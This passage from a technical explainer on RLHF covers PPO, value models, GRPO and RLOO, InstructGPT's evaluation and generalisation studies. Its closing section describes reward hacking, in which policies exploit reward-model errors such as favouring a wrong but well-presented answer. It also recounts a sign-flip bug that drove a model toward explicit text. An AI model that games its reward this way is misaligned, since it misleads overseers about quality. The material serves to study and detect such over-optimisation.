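| Log-probability gap | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| KL term (−β × gap) | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Score | – | – | 1.2 |
| Token reward | −0.03 | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| Return | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| Value estimate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Advantage | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

A token's return is the sum of its reward and all later rewards. For the first token it is −0.03 + 0.01 + 1.15 = 1.13, which equals the score minus the total penalty. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but developers usually leave this out for language models. With a discount of 1% per token, the score of a 500-token response would add less than 1% of its value to the first token's return.

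The value estimate is the value model's prediction of the return just before the policy chooses the token. The advantage is the return minus this estimate. All three advantages are positive because the response turned out better than the value model predicted, so training will make all three tokens more probable in this context.

These advantages are noisy because they use the whole return, which depends on everything the policy wrote afterwards. PPO can reduce the noise by relying more on the value model. In the extreme case, the advantage is the token's reward plus the next value estimate, minus the value estimate before the token. This gives −0.03 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.07 for the first token, and 0.11 and 0.15 for the second and third. If the value model is wrong, these figures are wrong too.

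Generalised advantage estimation uses a setting called λ to move between the two. The figures in the table correspond to λ = 1, and the short-sighted ones to λ = 0. A common choice is λ = 0.95, which would give 0.31, 0.25 and 0.15.

### Clipping the update

Generating responses is slow, so PPO takes several update steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the advantages become less and less reliable as it changes. PPO tracks this with a ratio for each token, the probability under the current policy divided by the probability when the policy wrote the response. For each token, it maximises the smaller of two quantities:

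ratio × advantage, and clipped ratio × advantage

With a clip setting of 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the first token in the example had a probability of 0.40 when the policy wrote it, and updates have raised this to 0.52. The ratio is now 1.3. The unclipped quantity is 1.3 × 0.33 = 0.43 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 0.33 = 0.40, so PPO uses the clipped one, which is smaller. The clipped quantity is constant once the token's probability passes 0.48, where the ratio is 1.2, so beyond that point the token no longer pushes the policy in either direction.

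If the token's advantage had been −0.33, the unclipped quantity would have been the smaller one (−0.43 against −0.40), so PPO would still push the token's probability down. Clipping removes the incentive to continue a change that has already gone far enough, but still lets PPO correct a change in the wrong direction. It is not a hard limit, because updates for other tokens can still change this token's probability.

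Clipping limits how fast the policy moves, while the KL penalty penalises it for ending up far from the reference model. The clipped ratio starts again from 1 with every new batch, so a token's probability could grow by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten iterations and end up about six times higher.

Training the value model on the same batch reduces the squared difference between its estimates of expected reward and the returns, so the estimates adjust as the policy improves. The program then discards the responses and starts again with new prompts.

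### The four models in memory

PPO needs four language models at once, two of which change during training.

| Model | What it does | Changes in training? | Size for the largest InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes | 175 billion parameters |
| Reference model | Gives the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | 175 billion |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No | 6 billion |
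| Value model | Predicts the remaining reward at each token | Yes | 6 billion |

The four models used to train the largest InstructGPT had 362 billion parameters in total, because the reward and value models had only 6 billion each. Four full-size models would have had 700 billion.

The models being trained take up far more memory than the frozen ones. In a common set-up, a frozen parameter takes 2 bytes, while a trained parameter takes about 16, because the program also stores a more precise copy of it, its gradient and two running averages used by the optimiser. With four models of 7 billion parameters each, the policy and the value model would take 112 gigabytes each, and the two frozen models would take 14 gigabytes each, not counting working memory. Removing the value model would cut the total from 252 gigabytes to 140.

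### InstructGPT's settings

Ouyang and colleagues trained each policy on 256,000 episodes, with one prompt and one response per episode. The table compares their choices with those in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which uses Pythia, a family of open models, to reproduce OpenAI's earlier work on summarising Reddit posts.

| Setting | InstructGPT | Summarisation |
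|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Different prompts | About 31,000 | 116,722 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Updates per batch | 8, each on 64 responses | 4, each on all 512 |
| β | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Clip setting | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.7 |
| Value model starts as | The reward model | The reward model |

InstructGPT's run had 500 iterations and about 4,000 updates. Each response contributed to one update, whereas the summarisation runs used each response four times. Ouyang and colleagues did not discount future rewards. They kept a moving average of the policy's parameters, which smooths out the effect of individual updates. For the main InstructGPT models, they mixed ordinary pre-training text into the updates to preserve abilities that stage three would otherwise weaken.

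The reward model is a natural starting point for the value model because both take text as input and output one number, and at the end of a response their targets are nearly the same. But the reward model is trained to score only finished responses. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model outputs −4.87 after the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end. The value model therefore has to learn to estimate the value of unfinished responses during stage three.

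### Why the stage is hard to run

Small implementation details can determine whether PPO works. Huang and colleagues list more than 20, several of which are missing from OpenAI's papers or appear only in the accompanying code.

One is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a different probability on each pass. PPO's ratios should be exactly 1 before the first update, but dropout moves them away from 1. It also makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three stages.

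Programs process responses in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. Training ignores these tokens. Developers often use the same token to mark the end of a response, so fine-tuning ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues fixed this by using a separate padding token.

Comparisons train the reward model's output only at the end marker, so its score for an unfinished response has no meaning. Huang and colleagues replaced the score with −1 if the marker was missing, as they understood OpenAI's method to do. This discourages unfinished responses only if finished ones usually score above −1. Their largest reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to two summaries from a small supervised model. If most of a policy's responses scored that low, the policy could get a higher reward by never finishing.

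Rescaling the rewards can also have side effects. Huang and colleagues tried dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. The policy then wrote shorter summaries, and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the policies trained with and without rescaling did about equally well, so the rescaling had mainly changed the length of the summaries.

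With the details in place, the method worked well for larger models. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all three stages without tuning it, and repeated their training with four random seeds. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and length can sway a judge, but the policies also won more often than the supervised models when the researchers compared summaries of the same length.

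Two runs with 1-billion-parameter models went wrong under the same settings. Their policies moved about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model and began to run words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The failure was not visible in the training figures, because these runs achieved a higher net reward than the others. At a β of 0.05, the penalty was 2.5 points for 50 nats and 4.25 points for 85 nats, but the reward model's scores had risen by more than that.

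Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different seeds could end with quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Each adjustment raised β by 2% if the divergence was more than 20% above the target, and lowered it by 2% if the divergence was more than 20% below. This makes runs easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose the target.

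A programming error can do more damage than a bad setting, because reinforcement learning optimises whatever reward the code computes. Ziegler and colleagues describe a code change that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text that labellers would rate worst. This would normally lead to gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon produced only text of that kind. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

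In that case, anyone who read a few samples would have noticed the error. The reward curve alone might not have revealed it, since the reversed reward was rising as expected.

### Doing without the value model

The value model uses memory, needs its own training and adds settings that can go wrong. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that language models do not need it. Researchers developed PPO for policies that start out random, where one bad update can ruin the policy and noisy estimates are a serious problem. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible responses and gives most of the probability to a few tokens at each step, so updates are less likely to ruin it.

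They tested parts of this argument by simplifying PPO in steps. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on dialogue, they found that reward increased steadily with λ and was highest at 1, the setting that relies least on the value model's predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Both results suggest that PPO's protections are of little use when each update changes the policy only slightly.

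Ahmadian and colleagues also question the use of token-level weights. The reward model scores only complete responses, and the tokens chosen so far determine the next context, so they treat a response as a single action. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's task similarly, as one prompt, one response and one reward, although the PPO algorithm they used worked token by token.

REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, is the simplest method that follows from this view. It applies the identity for sampled responses directly and weights every token of a response by that response's net reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be the average net reward over training so far, which needs no extra network.

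However, a single average for all prompts has the weakness that scores are not comparable between prompts. If the responses to one prompt all score above that average, REINFORCE reinforces even the bad ones. A value model can account for such differences between prompts, but so can a baseline calculated separately for each prompt.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) sets that baseline for each response to the average net reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shen and colleagues trace to work published in 2024, also uses a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO usually keeps PPO's clipped ratios, but gives every token in a response the same advantage.

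The table shows both methods for four responses to one prompt.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net reward | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| RLOO baseline | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| RLOO advantage | 0.67 | 0.13 | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.47 | 0.29 | −0.59 | −1.18 |

The RLOO and GRPO advantages have the same signs and proportions within the group, and adding 10 to all four rewards would change none of them. If the spread were ten times smaller, with rewards of 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, the RLOO advantages would also be ten times smaller, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same.

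Dividing by the standard deviation should therefore speed up learning on prompts where a reward model gives nearly equal scores, a situation that Razin and colleagues found slows training. It also gives full weight to score differences that may be pure noise. When the scores for a prompt hardly differ, RLOO barely updates the policy, while GRPO uses their order to update it as strongly as when one response is clearly best.

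### How the simpler methods compare

Ahmadian and colleagues compared all the methods except GRPO on Reddit summaries and on dialogue about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged each policy's responses against the summaries or preferred responses in the datasets, and the figures are the resulting win rates. RLOO used four responses per prompt.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, LLaMA 7B |
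|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO without clipping, λ = 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The method in the second row still uses a value model and gives each token its own weight. REINFORCE did slightly better without either, which is the most direct evidence that the value model was unnecessary here. RLOO improved on REINFORCE by a larger margin, but it takes more time because it generates several responses per prompt. With two responses per prompt, RLOO still won 74.2% of the comparisons on summaries, and on dialogue with Pythia it did better with two than with four.

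RLOO also made better use of its samples than RAFT, which generates several responses and fine-tunes the policy only on the highest-scoring one. RAFT discards the information in the other responses and relies on the reward model to score the best response highest. When Ahmadian and colleagues added heavy random noise to the scores, RAFT's reward fell much more than RLOO's.

The evidence that PPO is worse is weaker than the table suggests. On dialogue with LLaMA, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. Responses this short may be a sign of poor training settings, and judges often favour longer ones. Huang and colleagues' PPO policy won nearly 80% of its comparisons on the same summarisation task, with a Pythia model of the same size. They used a different judge, so their figure cannot be used to rank PPO against RLOO, but it suggests that careful implementation can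 remove much of the gap. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check their win rates with human judges or study what happens when training continues too long.

Later practice supports dropping the value model more clearly than it shows PPO to be worse. Shen and colleagues call GRPO a turning point for training models to reason, because it needed less memory than PPO and achieved strong results in mathematics. Much of the work on reasoning uses rewards from automatic checks instead of a reward model, so it does not directly test the methods on human preferences. PPO has remained in use, for example in Malik and colleagues' 2025 tests of 17 reward models.

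Shen and colleagues review many methods that modify GRPO to address problems that remain after removing the value model. Some change which responses GRPO learns from or how it clips the ratios. Others correct statistical bias in the advantages or try to identify which parts of a response deserve credit. Shen and colleagues conclude that some failures involve both the choice of responses and the reward, so fixing only one is not enough.

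Credit assignment matters more as responses get longer. Giving every token the same advantage is reasonable for a 50-token summary. But when a model takes many steps with search engines or other tools and is rewarded only at the end, the same rule reinforces every mistake in a successful attempt and discourages every good step in a failed one. Ahmadian and colleagues' argument for treating a response as one action applies to tasks with no intermediate rewards, and they did not test tasks that have them.

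## Measuring what each stage adds

Policy optimisation trains the model to raise the reward model's score, so a rising score does not show that people will prefer the responses. Developers have to check whether people prefer them by using raters and tests that were not involved in training. They also compare each stage's model with the one before it to see whether the improvement was worth the extra training.

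### How OpenAI tested InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues split customers' prompts so that no customer supplied both training and test prompts. Labellers compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the researchers chose as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred its response.

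The test prompts came from customers who had written them for early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. They also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, which is text placed before the customer's prompt to make the model follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

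A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, repeated the comparisons. The team also ran public benchmarks for truthfulness, toxicity, bias and standard language tasks such as translation.

### What the labellers preferred

GPT-3 did worst. The prefix improved its responses, fine-tuning on demonstrations improved them more, and PPO produced the best model. The table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to other models of the same size. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks with instructions added.

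| Compared with | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix | 71% |
| The SFT model | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

Results were similar on the prompts written for GPT-3, and the second group of labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had the prefix.

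The FLAN and T0 models were each trained on about a million examples, yet they lost at least 70% of their comparisons with the SFT model, which had about 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The benefit of stage one therefore depended heavily on how closely the demonstrations resembled customers' requests.

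The win rates show that each stage helped, but they cannot be added up to find each stage's share of the total improvement. The SFT model ranked above GPT-3 with the prefix, yet InstructGPT beat both about equally often. The FLAN model won 30% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and InstructGPT won 73%. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78% of their direct comparisons.

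### Faults and costs

On tasks that should use only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, InstructGPT invented content in 21% of its responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter version, however, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

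InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request. The SFT model was the least toxic, but labellers liked its text least in this test, possibly because it wrote very short or broken continuations. InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, and it did worse on some standard language tasks.

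For the largest InstructGPT model, PPO took about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but the two together used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Because a small InstructGPT could beat a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, Ouyang and colleagues conclude that further work on existing models is a more cost-effective way to serve their customers than training larger ones.

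### What the comparison leaves open

The team that judged the results had also written the demonstrations and made the comparisons, under instructions from the same researchers. The second group of labellers came from the same companies. Their agreement shows that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of individual labellers, but it does not show that the wider public would share the labellers' preferences. The labellers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. More than 96% of the training data was in English.

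The comparison also changed several things at once. OpenAI added the labellers' rankings, more prompts and far more computation between the SFT model and InstructGPT. No SFT model received an equal amount of extra human work. The 73% win rate shows that stages two and three were useful together, but not whether more fine-tuning would have helped as much as reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

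One possible reason to continue after fine-tuning is that reinforcement learning prepares a model better for unfamiliar prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested this on LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. For general instructions, they tested existing models on other collections of prompts, including requests whose steps built on one another. GPT-4 compared the responses with reference answers.

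Kirk and colleagues found that the models trained with PPO did better than the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, especially when the test differed most from the training data. The advantage was less clear when they measured how far each model's performance fell between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The PPO models also produced less varied responses. As with InstructGPT, the PPO models benefited from human comparisons that the SFT models never received.

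Theory is of limited help here. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved a limit on how much worse a policy can do on new data than on its training data. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. But the proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the training data covers those features well, and it does not compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning.

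In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, using compass directions in training and left and right in the test. The prompt stated the new rule in both tests.

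The researchers first fine-tuned the model on each task, then continued with either more fine-tuning or PPO, using equal computation. The table shows performance under the changed rule. The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps.

| Task | Starting point | More fine-tuning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
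| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The text navigation result is the most striking because the model could already do the task under the new rule and lost that ability through fine-tuning. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert attributes this kind of damage to the source of the training text. Fine-tuning pulls a model towards text it might never have written, while reinforcement learning strengthens responses the policy already produces. Of the many ways to solve a task, reinforcement learning therefore tends to find one close to the starting model, which disrupts other abilities less.

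The experiment does not show whether the same result holds for human feedback. A program checked the answers, so no reward model could introduce errors. The program also identified the model's errors and allowed further attempts. Reinforcement learning raised performance on the changed card rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points with one.

Chu and colleagues still needed fine-tuning first. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program could not extract an answer. Too much fine-tuning also caused failure, because reinforcement learning could not then restore the model's performance under the new rule.

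### When fine-tuning gets comparable data

Later experiments suggest that narrow training data caused much of the memorisation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces it largely to prompts that never change during training. If every training prompt states the same rule, the model can lower its loss without using the rule in the prompt. With varied instructions and written reasoning in the demonstrations, fine-tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the gap as a data problem and proposes filtering the examples used to fine-tune models that process images and text.

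Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied what happens when fine-tuning uses as many responses per problem as reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of other tasks, including science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. It used eight responses per problem, whereas a typical fine-tuning dataset has one. The researchers enlarged the fine-tuning dataset in steps to remove this difference.

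| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Result on other tasks, compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct response per problem | About 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct responses as reinforcement learning used | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many responses in total, including incorrect ones | About 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, from the best mixture of sources | About 138,000 | Better |

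Responses with wrong final answers may have helped because they still contained correct steps. In the smaller datasets, responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. This fits Lambert's explanation, since the smaller model's responses were probably closer to what the base model would have written.

After these results, it is hard to defend a general claim that fine-tuning memorises. They do not make reinforcement learning unnecessary, though, because the best mixture took 90% of its responses from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. Format may also explain part of the differences. After fine-tuning on one Qwen3-14B response per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. That is far below chance, probably because many of its answers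 were in a form that the scoring program could not read. Hou and colleagues also used only rewards from automatic checks, whereas picking out the correct responses to open-ended requests requires a person or a reward model to judge them.

### Why a reward model can help without new data

Developers could also train the policy directly on the human comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Training a reward model first seems wasteful, because the reward model cannot contain any information about people's preferences that was missing from the comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions, including that the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same set of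 preferences.

In practice, the two routes gave different results. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both routes so that the algorithm could not explain the difference. In the direct route, the policy learned from the original human comparisons. In the other, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them. DPO then used the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as a new pair. After equal numbers of updates, the second route's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used less of the human data.

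Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate new samples barely improved the policy, so more training pairs were not enough to explain it. When they replaced the original data with GPT-4o's comparisons of the SFT model's own summaries, the second route only roughly matched the direct one, although using it after the direct one still improved the policy. They favour the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. The reward model can learn the simpler rule from limited data, and training against it restricts the search to policies that score well under that rule.

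If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, and the second route improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They also tried a reward that measured overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge could apply only by knowing that summary, and the second route brought no improvement.

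Both results support the explanation, although any method also has less room to improve a two-word summary. The experiments compared two ways of learning from preferences on one kind of task, so they do not show how much of InstructGPT's gain over its SFT model came from reinforcement learning.

### What to log during a run

No training method guarantees an improvement, so developers need to notice when a run goes wrong. The easiest checks use numbers the training program already has. The table lists four to log together, because any one of them can look normal while another shows a problem.

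| Value | Usual course | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Rises, then levels off | Jumps suddenly, or keeps rising while outside checks get worse |
| KL divergence | Starts at 0, rises, then levels off or fluctuates | Climbs steeply while the score barely improves |
| Response length | Settles at a level that suits the prompts | Rises with the score towards the maximum, or collapses to a few words |
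| Entropy | Falls gradually | Drops close to 0 early, or rises sharply as the text becomes incoherent |

Developers should log the score separately from the KL penalty, since both can change a lot while the net reward barely moves. In the two summarisation runs that ended with the model writing words without spaces, developers would have seen a problem in the KL divergence that they could not see in the net reward.

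Lambert says a very large KL divergence usually means a programming error or a broken model. No single limit suits every run, partly because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, a 50-token response has a total divergence of 1 nat and a 500-token response has 10. Logging the divergence per token as well shows whether a rise in the total comes from different wording or longer responses. A true KL divergence cannot be negative, so an average that stays below 0 suggests the program is calculating probabilities for a policy other than the one that generated the responses.

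Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. With two equally likely tokens it is 0.69 nats, and with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33. When entropy is near 0, the policy writes almost the same response every time, so methods such as GRPO have little difference in reward to learn from.

Some 2026 recipes for training models to use tools have no KL penalty. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his collaborators found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Their main difficulty was that the software generating the responses and the software training on them assigned different probabilities to the same tokens. Training became less stable when a task took more than ten assistant turns. Engineers should log this mismatch during such runs and stop a run if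 the mismatch keeps growing.

### Checks the policy was not trained to pass

A second reward model can score the same responses without influencing training. Developers should train it on different comparisons, and preferably from a different base model, because otherwise it may share the first model's errors. The two models' scores may be on different scales, so developers can track how often each one scores the policy's response above the SFT model's. If that rate keeps rising over several checks for the first model but falls for the second, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the first model. Developers should then stop the run, and can return to the saved version of the policy that the second model scored highest.

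The more important check is to have labellers compare the current policy, at intervals, with the SFT model and the last accepted version, on prompts absent from training. They should see the responses in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. Including some labellers from outside the training team would address part of the weakness in InstructGPT's evaluation. A run should stop if labellers clearly prefer the earlier version, or if the reward keeps rising through several rounds but their preference for the current policy does not increase.

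Win rates from small samples can easily be misleading. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 independent comparisons and 5 points with 400. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review which found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Win rates also need correcting for length, because both people and model judges may favour longer responses. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if both responses were equally long. One method fits a logistic regression to the judgements, with the difference in length as a variable. Suppose the policy wins 62% of comparisons, its response is always 100 words longer, and the regression attributes 0.4 of the log-odds to the extra length. The log-odds of 62% are 0.49, which leaves 0.09, or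 a length-controlled win rate of 52%. If the ordinary win rate rises while the length-controlled one stays flat, the policy is mainly learning to write more, and developers should stop and change the reward. But the correction can hide real progress, because some questions need longer answers.

Regression tests check whether training has damaged abilities that the SFT model already had. Developers choose the tests before the run, covering areas such as factual knowledge, mathematics, code and appropriate refusals, and repeat the same tests on saved versions of the model. For a score of 70% on a 1,000-question test, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a one-point fall is weak evidence of damage. A larger fall across consecutive versions is a reason to stop training if it affects an ability users need.

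The choice of tests matters as much as the threshold. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks could no longer separate the best models well. A test that is too easy may also miss a moderate loss of ability. The navigation experiment is a reason to include familiar tasks with changed instructions, because a test that used only compass directions would not have shown that the fine-tuned model could no longer navigate by left and right.

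## When the policy exploits the reward model's errors

A policy's reward-model score can keep rising while people like its responses less and less. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy earns the reward without doing the task. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

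A reward model learns from comparisons of responses generated by earlier policies, so it is fairly accurate on similar responses. For kinds of response that those policies rarely generated, its scores are close to guesses, some too low and some too high. Policy optimisation makes the underrated responses rarer and the overrated ones more common, so the errors do not cancel out.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses.

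| Response | Reference probability | Reward-model score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: correct but vague | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C: wrong but well presented | 0.02 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

If labellers compare pairs of different responses drawn from the reference model, 92% of the pairs are A against B. The reward model correctly scores A above B and is wrong only about the pairs that include C. Its accuracy is therefore 92%, much higher than InstructGPT's reward model achieved on real comparisons.

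The next table shows the best policy for three values of β, found by multiplying each reference probability by e^(score/β) and rescaling.

| β | A | B | C | Mean score | Mean true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 1.13 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.42 | −0.66 | 2.88 |

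At β = 1, B loses probability mostly to A, so quality improves. Once B has almost no probability left, the score can rise only if probability moves from A to C, which lowers quality. The mean score rises throughout, so it does not show the drop in quality. At β = 0.1, nearly all pairs of different responses from the new policy are A against C, and the reward model ranks fewer than one pair in a thousand correctly.

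Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace such errors to compression. The reward model reduces accuracy, tone, safety and much else to one number, so a valid proof and an invented argument can get the same score. Features such as length or polite phrasing often go with good responses, and a policy can produce them more easily than better reasoning.

### What people saw in over-optimised summaries

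Stiennon and colleagues trained several PPO policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an early version of their reward model. They then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with those that Reddit users had written. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their reward model scores rose.

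The researchers also looked for specific errors in their later reward models. They added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 26% of the time. But the larger model was worse at detecting repetition. It scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

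Fixed formulas can fail in the same way. ROUGE, an older measure, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference. Choosing the highest-scoring of many summaries by ROUGE made quality peak sooner, and at a much lower level, than choosing by reward-model score.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves the policy

That experiment used best-of-n sampling, in which a larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence from the original model has a simple formula:

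KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × u^(n−1), because any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n − 1) × the average of log u. Under this density, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This assumes that ties are too rare to matter.

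With n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. It reaches 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and only 10 nats at n = 60,000, so moving far from the original model this way takes a very large number of samples. PPO has no such limit, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, labellers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good, although the PPO policies had moved further in KL divergence.

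### The shape of the curve

Locating the peak precisely takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

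The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

PPO: d × (a − b × log d)

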